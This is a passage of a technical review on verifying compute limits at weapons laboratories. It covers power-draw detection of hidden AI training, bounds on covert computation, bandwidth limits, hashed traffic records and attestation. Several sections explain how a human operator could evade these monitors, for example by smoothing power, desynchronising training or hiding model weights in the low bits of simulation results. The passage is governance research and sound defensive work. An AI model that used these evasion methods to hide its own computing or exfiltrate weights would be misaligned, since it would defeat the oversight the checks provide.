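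Kimpson, Baker and Graham also simulated operators who tried to hide their runs. Over a day of monitoring, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the tracker detected 87% of the best-hidden runs. Hiding a run this well took 93% more computing to reach the same result. Another way of hiding runs took 267% more, and the tracker detected every such run within six hours. Both percentages for extra computing come from training a model with only 30 million parameters, so they may differ for large models.

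At the laboratory with 10,000 H100s, a 93% increase in running time would lengthen a run of 10^26 operations from 117 days to 226, which is still less than a year. A run of 10^24 operations would take 54 hours instead of 28. Monitoring for longer would not catch all the remaining runs, because in about one run in eight the evidence did not build up over time.

### Other loads with the same rhythm

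These detection rates apply to a facility whose honest work is inference. A weapons laboratory's honest work is largely simulation, so another of the study's tests matters more. Kimpson, Baker and Graham built three classifiers that separated simulated training from inference perfectly. They then gave the classifiers five loads that don't train a model:

| Load | Recordings scored as training |
|---|---|
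| Training steps whose updates the program discards | 100% |
| Calculation of gradients without any update | 97–100% |
| Non-AI program loop with a training-like cycle | 100% |
| Chip power controller that cycles at 0.4 Hz | 100% |
| Inference with requests arriving in regular waves | 100% |

The non-AI loop was the simulated power curve for training, with the curve's edges softened, rather than a real program. The result therefore shows what would happen if a physics simulation had such a curve, not that any simulation does. If one did, a better classifier would not help, because no method that uses only the power curve can tell apart two loads with the same curve.

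The false alarm would also come quickly. To judge a long run, the monitor compares each five-minute score with 5,000 scores from honest recordings. If p is roughly the share of honest scores at least as high, the monitor calculates

e = 1 / (2√p)

and multiplies the values of e from successive windows until the product exceeds 1,000. An average honest window has p = 0.5 and e = 0.71, which shrinks the product. A simulation that outscored all 5,000 honest recordings would have p = 1/5,001 and e ≈ 35. Two such windows give a product of about 1,250, so the alarm would go off after ten minutes.

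### Do real simulations have such a rhythm?

A simulation's time steps could make its power use rise and fall regularly. The chips may also wait for one another many times within a step, but these pauses are often too short for a facility meter to record. Programs save checkpoints, copies of their state from which they can restart after a failure, but these are usually minutes or hours apart, which is far too slow for the tracker. The time steps are therefore the most likely cause of false alarms.

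Supercomputer staff have long known that simulations do not draw steady power. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2013) reported sudden changes tied to phases of computation, some as fast as a single cycle of the alternating current, a sixtieth of a second. Rogers's *So… You want to install an exscale supercomputer* describes "sharp and periodic power demands" from Cholla, a simulation of gas in space, on Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer, but does not give their period. Like Cholla, weapons codes simulate fluids in motion. During a Linpack run, Frontier's power draw swung by more than 10 megawatts several times, for about five seconds each time.

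Some simulations draw much steadier power. *Vendor-neutral and Production-grade Job Power Management in High Performance Computing*, by Kulshreshtha, Patki and colleagues, compares programs on a Livermore GPU machine. LAMMPS, which simulates atoms, drew nearly constant power, and the power draw of Laghos, a fluid simulation, varied only slightly. But Quicksilver, a public stand-in for Livermore's Monte Carlo particle-transport code, had a clear periodic pattern.

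Quicksilver completed 40 time steps in about 13 seconds, or roughly three per second. That rate is above the tracker's range, but it depends on problem size. A problem ten times as large took 348 seconds. If it also had 40 steps, each took about 8.7 seconds, a rate below the range. A problem of intermediate size could therefore have a step rate within the range.

*Understanding Power and Energy Utilization in Large Scale Production Physics Simulation Codes* (Ryujin, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) contains the published measurements closest to weapons work. It covers production codes at Livermore, including Ares, which can model high explosives. One Ares problem had 25,000 time steps and ran for "several hours" on 72 nodes of a machine without GPUs. If that means three to ten hours, Ares completed between 0.7 and 2.3 steps a second. A run on 20 GPUs took about as long, while one on 320 GPUs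 was 3.3 times as fast as the 72-node run. The same simulation could fall inside or outside the tracker's range depending on how many chips it used.

Real training runs also vary more than the study assumes. Llama 3.1's 6.2-second step corresponds to 0.16 Hz. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) cites logged jobs with steps of 10 to 16 seconds. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) reports power swings in H100 training jobs with periods from one second to tens of seconds.

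| Work | Cycles or steps per second | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Training in the simulated facility | 0.5–1.5 | Assumption |
| Rhythm in Dominion's records | 0.40 | Measured power |
| Llama 3.1 405B training | 0.16 | Step time |
| Other logged training jobs | 0.06–0.1 | Step time |
| Ares on 20 GPUs | 0.7–2.3 | Estimate from running time |
| Ares on 320 GPUs | 2.3–7.6 | Estimate from running time |
| Quicksilver, small problem | 3 | Step time |
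| Quicksilver, ten times larger | 0.1 | Step time, if it had 40 steps |

The monitor could search for slower rhythms by using longer frames, and would need to in order to catch a run like Llama's. But the wider search range would also include more simulations.

Two workloads with the same step rate can still have different power curves. A grid simulation may pause so briefly between steps that its power hardly dips. Even a shallow dip could still score highly if the machine's power were otherwise steady, because the tracker compares each frequency with the rest of the signal.

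The largest set of measurements, covering more than 840,000 jobs on Summit, cannot settle the matter. Shin and colleagues found that the strongest power cycles in these jobs most often lasted about 200 seconds (0.005 Hz), but they averaged the data over ten seconds, which hides any cycle faster than 0.05 Hz. They also report that 96.9% of jobs had no large swings. However, they counted only changes of at least 868 watts per node, or 38% of a node's maximum power, so a 30% dip like the one in the training model would not have counted.

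Ryujin and colleagues published only the average power of each run. Their GPU machine, Sierra, had a meter on each section of 360 nodes, but each meter took only one reading a second, half the tracker's minimum rate. An open supercomputing centre could fill this gap by installing a faster meter and running unclassified physics codes on thousands of GPUs. For AI, *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) provides a public set of measured power curves that could replace some of the simulated data.

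### A list of known rhythms

Gravitational-wave researchers face a similar problem, because their own instruments produce steady signals that can be mistaken for gravitational waves. They keep a list of these signals and discard any candidate that matches one. Kimpson, Baker and Graham suggest that a monitor could do the same for each facility. They point out that the monitor would need access to the hardware to build the list, and that an operator who knew the list could train at a listed frequency.

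A catalogue seems best suited to equipment with a fixed rhythm. Parshall reports that ordinary equipment at Berkeley Lab pulses at 1.00, 1.17 and 3.17 Hz, and the first two fall within the tracker's range. A simulation's rhythm can change with the size of the problem and the number of chips, so the catalogue would soon grow. If each entry covered three of the tracker's 23 bands to allow for some drift, eight well-spaced entries would cover all 23 and leave none to search.

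The monitor could instead set the alarm threshold from recordings of the laboratory's own simulations, but this would bring back the problems of reference recordings. In particular, if more than 1% of the recordings had a strong rhythm, the threshold would rise to their level and the tracker might miss real training.

### Smoothed power and training out of step

An operator may smooth its power draw for reasons unrelated to an agreement. Sudden swings can damage generators. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that Southern Company, an American utility, limits variations between 0.1 and 5 Hz to 10 megawatts. El Capitan, with a peak draw of 36 megawatts, could exceed such a limit. The laboratory with 10,000 H100s would have difficulty exceeding it, because its chips draw only about 10 megawatts. A monitor could therefore reasonably ask why the laboratory needed smoothing equipment.

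*EasyRider* proposes capacitors and batteries in each rack that store energy during dips and release it during peaks, so the building's meter would record only gradual changes. Kimpson, Baker and Graham did not simulate storage large enough to flatten the load entirely. They suggest putting a meter between the storage and the chips, or on the storage itself, which must charge and discharge in time with the training. With storage in every rack, the monitor would need meters inside the computer room, which would make the method much less appealing to a weapons laboratory.

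Software can also smooth the power draw. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a program that draws extra power to even out the swings and lowers performance by less than 3%. If the chips themselves drew the extra power, a meter closer to them would still measure the smoothed power.

The tracker also depends on chips working in step. If groups of chips train separately and seldom compare results, each group's power use may keep its own rhythm and drift out of step with the others. Independent rhythms partly cancel, so the combined swing of N equal groups grows roughly with √N while their total power grows with N. With 100 groups, the swing relative to total power would be about a tenth of what it would be if all the chips worked in step. A separate meter for each group might recover the signal, but this is untested, and Parshall notes that nobody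 has published power measurements of such a run. The run's electricity use would still appear in the building's total.

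## Theory: how much hidden computing a power reading leaves possible

Every operation uses energy, so a monitor who cannot tell what kind of work a machine does might still limit how much of it goes undeclared. Baker and colleagues proposed estimating the total amount of computing from electricity use, but the energy per operation depends on the work, which the operator chooses. To measure how much cheating this allows, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate β (beta), the largest amount of hidden computing that a power reading cannot rule out, as a multiple of what the machine could do in the same period.

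### Deriving β

Circuits use energy when they switch between 0 and 1. Let C be their total capacitance (the charge they hold per volt), α the fraction of it that switches in each clock cycle, V the supply voltage and f the number of cycles per second. The switching power is then αCV²f. A chip that completes n operations per cycle performs nf operations a second, and dividing the power by that rate gives the energy per operation:

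r = αCV² / n

The clock speed f cancels out, but the operator controls all the remaining terms. Shorter numbers need less circuitry per operation, zeros cause little switching, and a slower clock allows a lower voltage. A power meter outside the chip cannot separate these effects.

Over a whole monitoring period, the machine uses

E = r_D × D + r_H × H + E₀

where D is the number of declared operations, H the number of hidden ones, r_D and r_H their average energy costs, and E₀ the overhead, such as idle power and cooling. The monitor knows E and D but has only a range for each of the costs and the overhead. The limit on H follows in four steps:

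1. The monitor can raise an alarm only if E is higher than any honest run could explain. With r_high as the highest plausible cost of a declared operation, that level is r_high × D plus the highest plausible overhead.
2. A cheat runs the declared work at its lowest cost, r_low, keeps the overhead to a minimum and chooses the cheapest hidden operations, at r_hidden each. If ΔE₀ is the gap between the highest and lowest overhead, the unused energy pays for H = [(r_high − r_low) × D + ΔE₀] / r_hidden.
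3. Let M be the number of operations the machine could perform in the period at its peak rate in the declared number format, and let h = D / M. Dividing H by M gives the *energy cap*: h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + ΔE₀ / (r_hidden × M).
4. Hidden work also needs machine time. The declared work takes up at least a share h of the period, which leaves 1 − h. If the chip's peak rate in the hidden format is γ times its peak rate in the declared format, the *free-time cap* is (1 − h)γ.

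The hidden work has to fit under both caps, so

β(h) = min[energy cap, (1 − h)γ]

As the amount of declared work increases, a cheater can pass off more energy use as part of it but has less time for hidden computing. The worst case for the monitor is the value of h at which the energy and time caps on hidden computing are equal.

β can exceed 1 because M counts operations in the declared format, and the hidden work may use a faster one. Nvidia's A100, an older data-centre chip, peaks at 312 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and 624 trillion in 8-bit, so γ = 2. If 16-bit declared work takes half the period, 8-bit work in the other half can add up to a full M.

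Kimpson and colleagues assume that nobody can forge the meter's readings and that the declared work ran. They treat proving that it ran as a separate problem, but at a weapons laboratory this is a large part of the difficulty. An operator who could declare simulations without running them could use all the time and energy declared for them on training.

### Measurements on one type of chip

To put numbers into the formula, Kimpson and colleagues multiplied matrices on an A100 in five number formats, from 32 bits down to 8, using six kinds of data. The energy per operation varied by a factor of 13.5 across formats and by a factor of 1.9 across kinds of data, with zeros using the least. Moving the data from main memory, instead of keeping it near the arithmetic circuits, added only 4%.

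They found the cost of a hidden operation by adding more and more 8-bit multiplications of zeros to a fixed amount of 16-bit work and measuring how much the energy rose. This leaves out the idle power that the chip would have drawn anyway. The main results, in picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule) and watts, were:

| Quantity | Value on the A100 |
|---|---|
| Declared 16-bit operation | 1.10 to 2.19 pJ |
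| Hidden 8-bit operation | At least 0.51 pJ |
| Overhead | 59.8 to 101.0 W |

The two caps are equal when the declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity, or about 131 trillion operations a second. The uncertainty of 1.09 pJ per operation is then 143 watts, and the overhead adds another 41. At 0.51 pJ each, 184 watts can power about 360 trillion hidden operations a second, which is 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit peak, so β is 1.16 in the worst case.

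A single run may not be able to combine the lowest-energy declared work, the lowest overhead and the lowest-energy hidden work, so Kimpson and colleagues also tried the attack. In each ten-second test, an honest run did a fixed number of 16-bit multiplications on data that took a lot of energy to process, then idled. A cheating run did the same number on data that took less energy and used the savings for hidden 8-bit work. In the tests with the least declared work, the honest runs averaged 1,291 joules and the cheating runs 1,279. The most successful attack used 41% of the chip's capacity for hidden work without exceeding the alarm level.

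The hidden operations in that attack used only 0.54 pJ each, close to the energy needed to multiply zeros, which does no useful work. Blocks of a real language model used at least 2.53 pJ per operation in another of their experiments. At that rate, the same energy would have powered about a fifth as many operations, or 0.09 of the chip's capacity. An operator also can't choose the numbers in a physics simulation as freely as those in a test. But the operator may know that its numbers take little energy to process, while the monitor has to allow for numbers that take more.

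Other parts of the experiment probably also make β look too small. The computing centre did not let the researchers fix the clock speed, so they could not measure the effect of voltage, which they estimated at a factor of about 1.5. They also read the energy from the chip's own counter. An off-chip meter would include losses from cooling and power conversion, which would make the overhead less certain.

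### Restrictions that lower β

A monitor can lower β by learning more about the declared work or by making assumptions about the hidden work. Each row of the table adds a restriction to those above it. The operation counts are for 10,000 A100s over a year, scaled up from the result for one chip. Kimpson and colleagues give no limit for many chips, because an operator could divide the declared work among the chips in whatever way helped it most.

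| Restriction | β | Hidden operations per year | Demand on a weapons laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check of the declared number format | 1.16 | 1.1 × 10^26 | State the format and let the monitor confirm it |
| Readings of clock speed and memory use | No figure | No figure | Lock the clocks or admit more sensors |
| Re-running of the declared work | 0.34 | 3.3 × 10^25 | Share code and data |
| Assumption that hidden work costs as much as the measured language-model blocks | 0.071 | 7.0 × 10^24 | None |
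| Assumption that the chip is never cold | 0.059 | 5.8 × 10^24 | None |

Even at the lowest value, a machine of this size could complete a hidden run of 10^24 operations in about nine weeks. A run of 10^26 would take 17 years.

A weapons laboratory could probably disclose that its codes use FP64, since most physical simulations do. Confirming this would be harder, because the monitor would need the same kind of proof it needs to establish that the declared work ran.

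Locked clocks seem the easiest demand for the laboratory to accept, because they would reveal nothing about its programs, though they would slow its computing somewhat. Kimpson and colleagues also mention signed clock readings from the chip and an antenna beside the rack, and they judge that none of the three measures is ready for use. The laboratory would have good reason to refuse the antenna, since other researchers have recovered the structure of neural networks from a GPU's magnetic emissions.

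Readings of memory use could reveal more, and they may matter more for monitoring simulations than for monitoring AI. Fetching a number from main memory takes about a hundred times as much energy as fetching it from memory on the chip. The A100 tests hardly showed this difference, because matrix multiplication reuses each number many times. Kimpson and colleagues expect a much larger effect in programs that spend most of their time waiting for memory, as many physics codes do.

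Re-running the work lowers β more than any other demand on the laboratory, but it is also the demand a laboratory is least likely to accept, at least if the work is re-run on the monitor's own computers. How much it lowers β also depends on the clock. If the monitor re-runs the work without knowing the original machine's voltage, β stays at about 1. The figure of 0.34 also assumes that the energy per operation differs by only 0.05 pJ between the two sides' hardware. A difference of 0.2 pJ, which might occur between chips from different makers, raises β to about 0.54.

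The laboratory does not have to do anything to meet the last two restrictions, but the monitor bears the risk of being wrong. The language-model blocks came from one layer of Pythia-6.9B, a small open model, and processed real text in 8-bit arithmetic. The layer was already trained, and the experiment did no training. Kimpson and colleagues do not claim that all useful computing uses as much power.

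The paper gives no value for these two assumptions without re-running, but its formula yields about 0.39. On 10,000 A100s, that allows 3.8 × 10^25 hidden operations a year. A laboratory that kept its code secret could therefore satisfy a monitor enforcing a 10^26 limit with annual checks, if the monitor had another way to confirm the declared work and its number format. The laboratory could not satisfy a monitor enforcing a 10^24 limit, because it could complete a hidden run of that size in ten days.

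The monitor might instead assume that hidden training uses 16-bit arithmetic, which lowers β from 1.16 to 0.66. Kimpson and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that training a strong model from scratch with 8-bit whole numbers is not viable. The assumption is weaker for newer chips, which support 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats. NVIDIA lists training speeds in both formats for its Rubin GPU, which Los Alamos chose for Mission.

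### A worked example: training beside FP64 simulation

The A100 experiments did not include FP64, so they give no β for a typical physics simulation. But the free-time cap requires only peak rates, which chipmakers publish. The following example is not from the paper.

Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 of El Capitan's MI300A chips. It declares FP64 simulations that fill 90% of the machine's time, and the monitor accepts this, so h = 0.9. AMD gives the chip's peak as 122.6 teraFLOPS for FP64 matrix arithmetic and 980.6 for 16-bit. Hence γ = 8, and the free-time cap is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8. In a month of 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, the free tenth of the time allows

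10,000 × 980.6 × 10^12 × 0.1 × 2,592,000 ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 operations

At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would take 39 months. The table shows the same calculation for other formats and for 10,000 Rubin GPUs, each with an FP64 peak of 33 teraFLOPS. The last column is based on training at 35% of the peak rate, as was the earlier estimate of how fast El Capitan could train a model.

| Chip and hidden format | γ | Free-time cap | Operations per month at peak | Months to 10^26 at peak | Months to 10^26 at 35% |
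|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI300A, 16-bit | 8 | 0.8 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 39 | 112 |
| MI300A, 8-bit | 16 | 1.6 | 5.1 × 10^24 | 20 | 56 |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 121 | 12 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 10 | 28 |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 530 | 53 | 4.5 × 10^25 | 2.2 | 6.3 |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 1,061 | 106 | 9.1 × 10^25 | 1.1 | 3.1 |

A tenth of the MI300A machine's time is too little to finish a 10^26 run within a year. It could be enough on the Rubin chips, because their low-precision arithmetic is so much faster than their FP64. Under a 10^24 limit, even the MI300A machine could finish a forbidden run in 12 days at peak speed, or 34 days at 35% of peak.

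The example's h of 0.9 is generous to the monitor, because the formula measures declared work against the chip's peak rate, not by the hours the chip is busy. El Capitan runs HPCG at less than 1% of its Linpack speed, so a similar simulation could occupy the machine for 90% of the month and still have an h below 0.01. The free-time cap would then cover almost the whole machine. To use 0.9, the monitor would need evidence that the secret code cannot run much faster than it does. It would also need to consider whether training could use the matrix units while the simulation waits for memory, which nobody appears to have tested.

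### Why FP64 could widen the energy cap

The power meter helps in this example only if the energy cap is lower than the free-time cap. The main part of the energy cap is h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden, so it rises when declared operations use more energy or hidden ones use less. Hiding low-precision training beside declared FP64 simulation could combine the two. *Emulating DGEMM and ZGEMM with INT8 Matrix Engines on Intel Arc GPUs* (2026) gives the energy of a multiplication and addition on an Intel graphics card as 100 pJ in FP64 and 1 pJ in 8-bit integers. With a ratio like that, each percentage point of uncertainty about the energy use of FP64 leaves enough energy for one hidden 8-bit operation per declared operation.

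The ratio is probably lower on chips designed for simulation. Suppose an MI300A draws the same peak power in every format, so that an FP64 operation uses eight times as much energy as a 16-bit one. If u is the fractional uncertainty in the energy per FP64 operation, the energy cap without overhead is 0.9 × 8 × u. This equals the free-time cap of 0.8 when u is 11%. If u is larger, the power reading rules out nothing beyond what the limited free time already rules out. The 11% threshold is the same for any chip on which an operation that runs γ times as fast uses 1/γ of the energy. The FP64 work takes nine tenths of the time, and 11% of its energy is about what the chip would use at the same power in the remaining tenth, so a monitor with that much uncertainty cannot tell whether the chip was idle then.

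Reaching 11% without re-running the code looks difficult. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* reports a 159-watt difference in power draw between FP64 inputs. At 2.53 pJ per operation, that difference could power 63 trillion hidden operations a second, a fifth of an A100's 16-bit peak. The type of program may matter even more. TOP500 lists El Capitan's Linpack efficiency as 60.94 gigaFLOPS per watt, or about 16 pJ per FP64 operation, including overhead. HPCG runs at a much lower speed, so even if it drew half as much power as Linpack, it would use about 50 times as much energy per operation.

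An operator could also declare native FP64 arithmetic and secretly emulate it with low-precision operations. On the Intel card, emulating large matrix multiplications took 4.4 to 12 times less energy and about a tenth of the time. *High-Performance and Power-Efficient Emulation of Matrix Multiplication using INT8 Matrix Engines* (2025) also found that emulating large FP64 multiplications was faster and more power-efficient than running them natively. The operator could use the saved energy and time for hidden work, and the emulated results could be accurate enough to pass as native FP64. The savings would be small for codes that rarely multiply dense matrices.

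Nobody has measured the energy cap for low-precision training hidden beside FP64 simulation. An open laboratory could measure it by repeating the A100 experiments on MI300A chips with unclassified physics codes, if it let the researchers lock the clocks and attach an off-chip meter.

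## Engineering designs: network limits, traffic records and signed workload reports

The power calculations assume that the declared work really ran. Engineers have proposed equipment that could verify this, and other equipment that would make a large training run impractical whatever the operator declared. They designed it for AI data centres. Most of it exists only on paper, but treaty drafters already rely on it. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, five include limits on network speed, four cryptographic proof of training, and three re-running.

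### A speed limit between groups of chips

Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into groups of 128 chips. The network would run at full speed within each group, but special equipment would limit it to 1 megabit per second between groups, compared with 400 gigabits per second on a standard fast link. Inspectors would check the equipment through visits and cameras, without needing to see any code.

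AI inference can work within this limit because text takes up little space. From published speeds for Llama 3.1 405B, Scher and Thiergart calculate how many tokens a group must receive, at 17 bits per token:

(5,000 tokens per second / 16 chips) × 128 chips × 17 bits ≈ 85 kilobytes per second

Ordinary training of the same model needs the 131 gigabytes per second mentioned earlier, about 1.5 million times as much. Developers can shrink this traffic, so Scher and Thiergart set the limit with a run in mind that sends a hundredth of the data a hundredth as often. That run still needs 13.1 megabytes per second, so the limit would slow it about a hundredfold. They also consider a run that gives each group different layers of one model. Even with its data compressed a hundredfold, it would process only about 1,250 tokens a second, roughly one two-thousandth the rate of Llama's training run.

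Scher and Thiergart think engineers could develop the equipment in under two years, mostly from existing parts. It would need a physical switch that restores full speed, perhaps every 48 hours, because loading Llama at the limited speed would take 75 days. Each group might also need a metal enclosure to block radio signals, since a hidden transmitter as fast as a 5G phone could carry enough data for training.

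### Training that communicates little

The network limit has to remain effective as research on low-communication training advances. Much of that research builds on a method called DiLoCo, in which each group of chips trains separately for many steps and then sends the changes in its parameters. If a parameter starts at 5.0 and two groups end at 4.8 and 4.6, the average decrease is 0.3. A second optimiser uses that 0.3 as a gradient to update the shared model before the next round.

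In the original method, every group had to wait for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind, removes the wait. A central program merges updates from whichever groups have sent them, and the others catch up later. In experiments on roughly a thousand chips, the resulting models performed about as well as conventionally trained ones. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces the exact average with an approximate one, so chips are idle less often. It reports results comparable or nearly identical to DiLoCo's.

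Compression has improved as well. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart had to rely on 117-fold compression shown only for fine-tuning. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, cites 146-fold compression with negligible loss of quality in training a newer model, Covenant-72B. Rahman's simulations suggest that large runs are feasible over connections of 100 megabits per second, at about three times the cost of training in one place. That speed is still a hundred times the proposed limit, but the limit would have to fall if the methods kept improving.

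### Why the limit would stop simulations first

Weapons laboratories don't publish how much network traffic their codes generate, so this comparison uses the grid simulation sketched earlier, in which each chip holds a cube of cells with 20 megabytes of data on each face. If a group's 128 chips form a block of 4 × 4 × 8 cubes, the block has 160 outer faces, and the group sends 3.2 gigabytes to its neighbours in every time interval. At 8.5 intervals per second, the group sends 27 gigabytes per second.

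| Work | Traffic per group, each direction | Effect of the 125 KB/s limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI inference | 85 KB/s | None |
| Low-communication training | 13.1 MB/s | About 100 times slower |
| Grid simulation | 27 GB/s | About 220,000 times slower |
| Ordinary training | 131 GB/s | About 1 million times slower |

Under the limit, an interval of the simulation that normally takes an eighth of a second would take seven hours. Raising the limit enough to run the simulation at normal speed would also allow low-communication training, because the simulation needs about 2,000 times as much bandwidth.

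Adding network delay instead of limiting bandwidth also fails, because it would slow simulations more than low-communication training. Rahman finds that delays of 100 milliseconds hardly affect such training, because sending the data takes far longer than that. A grid simulation can't start its next interval until the border values arrive, so the same delay would nearly double its running time. A solver like the one in HPCG would slow down even more, since it may need dozens of global sums per interval and has to wait for each.

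A laboratory could still accept the limit for work that fits inside one group, such as small jobs and many Monte Carlo simulations. Suppose it limits 7,000 of its 10,000 chips and keeps 3,000 on a fast network for large simulations. A run of 10^26 operations would take about 390 days on those 3,000 chips, instead of 117 on all 10,000, so it could not finish within a year. But the limit would not enforce a threshold of 10^24 operations, because a single group of 128 chips could reach that in three months. The laboratory would also need the full-speed switch to save its results, because copying the contents of one group's memory, about 10 terabytes, would take 2.6 years at the limited speed.

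### A record of everything that enters and leaves

A monitor could leave the internal network alone and record what crosses the machine's boundary. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a gateway to do this. They reason that secret training gains the operator little if neither the model nor its output can leave the machine. The gateway therefore sits on every external link, and the operator must be able to explain everything that passes through it.

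The monitor receives only *hashes* of the data. A hash is a short fingerprint, often 256 bits long, that anyone can calculate from the data but nobody can turn back into the data. Changing a single character produces a completely different hash. Outgoing data goes through four stages:

1. The gateway removes places where the operator could hide a message. Each packet of data has a header with fields that the sender can fill almost freely, such as port numbers, and the gateway overwrites these with random numbers. It also holds packets for a moment and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the operator can't signal through their timing.
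2. The gateway hashes the contents of each batch of packets and sends the hash to the monitor. Both sides note when it arrives.
3. The operator stores the original data.
4. Later, the monitor picks hashes at random. The operator takes the matching data to a secure facility and re-runs the declared work to show that it produces the same data.

Neither side has to trust a processor made by the other. To agree on random numbers, each side's device commits to a number before it receives the other's. The gateway then combines the two by writing a 1 wherever their bits differ and a 0 wherever they match, so 1011 and 0110 give 1101, and neither side can control the result. A glass splitter on the monitor's cable gives the operator a copy of the outgoing light, which the operator can use to confirm that the monitor receives correct hashes and nothing else.

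Random checks work because a cheat has to falsify many records. If p is the share of false records and n is the number the monitor checks, the chance of finding at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If the laboratory with 10,000 H100s had to invent declared work to hide a run of 10^26 operations, 32% of its records for the year would be false, and eight checks would have a 95% chance of exposing the fraud. For a run of 10^24 operations, only 0.3% of the records would be false, and the monitor would need about 1,000 checks for the same chance. These numbers don't apply if the laboratory trains on capacity that its declared work leaves idle.

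Nobody has built the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues tested a software simulation of it at 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. They think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. Tests of the hashing step alone look promising. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes a 32-core server that hashed traffic from a 400-gigabit link as fast as it arrived, when the packets held at least 1,500 bytes. The server could not keep up with the smallest packets, which can arrive at 595 million a second on such a link. Amodo Design plans to try programmable chips next, because a separate server for every link would take a lot of space.

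Recording the traffic between chips inside the boundary is harder. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists unresolved questions, including whether the light needs to be amplified after it passes through a splitter. It suggests starting with a demonstration limited to inference.

### Hiding a model in simulation results

Cankaya and colleagues assume the data centre serves language models to customers. They estimate that a centre with 100,000 chips would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the centre. A simulation could produce far more data per chip. If 10,000 H100s saved the contents of their memory every six hours, they would produce nearly 1,170 petabytes a year. The laboratory could keep most of these files on disks inside the boundary and send only finished results through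 the gateway.

The greater difficulty is that an operator can hide information in legitimate output. Re-running a language model doesn't always reproduce its text exactly, so a monitor has to tolerate small differences. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that an operator with 200,000 busy chips in a centre could use this tolerance to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

Simulation results offer even more room to hide data. An FP64 number has about 16 significant digits, and physicists rarely care about the last one. By changing only the final bit of each number, an operator could hide 1.6 terabytes in 100 terabytes of results. That is nearly twice the size of Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits per parameter. The monitor could rule this out only with a re-run that matched the results to the last bit.

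A hidden model could also stay inside the machine and send out only its answers. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya thinks it is much more realistic to hold secret signals sent by radio, sound or power line below kilobits per second than to eliminate them. One kilobit per second can carry about 59 tokens of text a second.

### Signed reports of which program ran

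With attestation, the evidence comes from the chip itself:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip and publishes a matching public key.
2. When a program loads, a protected circuit on the chip calculates the program's hash.
3. The chip signs the hash together with a new random number from the monitor, as in the signed telemetry described earlier.
4. The monitor checks the signature with the public key and looks for the hash on a list of approved programs.

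The list contains no code, but the monitor could learn from it how many programs the laboratory uses and how often it changes them. With regular reports, the monitor would also know when each program runs. It could recognise any public software on the list by hashing its own copy. The laboratory could prevent this by adding secret random text to each program before hashing it.

A hash identifies a program but doesn't show what it does. If the laboratory registered a training program as a fluid simulation, every later report would match the registered hash without revealing the training. Even a correctly labelled program may not be safe to approve, because the hash usually leaves out the program's input. Many scientific codes accept scripts, and a general tool such as a Python interpreter runs any script it receives. The list of approved programs would therefore have to include scripts too,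 and would need a new entry after every change to the code. Someone would still have to examine each program before approving it.

An earlier proposal, made by Yonadav Shavit in 2023, was for chips to occasionally store a hashed snapshot of the model parameters in their memory. An AI developer would keep records of its training runs and re-run parts of them to show inspectors that they produce the stored hashes. In a simulation, the memory holds temperatures and pressures instead, so the laboratory could explain a snapshot only by re-running the secret code. The monitor also couldn't treat changing snapshots as a sign of training, because a simulation rewrites its memory at every interval too.

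### The state of protected hardware

Attestation can be trusted only if the circuit that holds the key is secure. Nvidia's recent chips can run programs in a protected mode, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that such protection would withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. They describe a sturdier design, in which a secure processor beside each AI chip saves snapshots or controls which other chips that chip can reach. An enclosure around both destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. In November 2024 they estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

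In a 2026 overview, Cankaya advises the field to give up on chips that two rival states can both trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any circuits, and an inspector would struggle to find the change even with an electron microscope. Cankaya adds that nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides trust and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. On this view, guards and inspections will remain necessary for the foreseeable future, whatever enclosure surrounds the chip.

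### Proof without access

A *zero-knowledge proof* would avoid the need for trusted chips. It is a piece of mathematics that convinces the monitor of a statement such as

C(x, w) = y

where C is a program known to both sides, x and y are its public input and output, and w is data that stays secret. For AI, w could be the model's parameters. The monitor learns that the calculation was correct but nothing more about w.

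These proofs are slow to produce. Cankaya cites a system called zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens. At two operations per parameter for each token, the chip could have done the original work in 0.17 seconds at its peak speed, so the proof took almost 5,000 times as long. Checking records at random reduces the number of proofs needed. With 3,000 such proofs, the monitor could be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the records are false, and one A100 could produce them in 28 days.

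For a weapons code, C is secret. Standard systems hide a neural network's parameters but reveal its structure, and the systems that also hide the structure handle only convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition. A laboratory could in theory treat its program as secret input to a public, general-purpose processor, but this would require more computation. The proofs also work with whole numbers, so a simulation in FP64 would need a computationally demanding conversion. All of the measured computing requirements come from AI models. Before anyone could prove that a secret program doesn't train a model, the two sides would have to agree on a mathematical definition of training.

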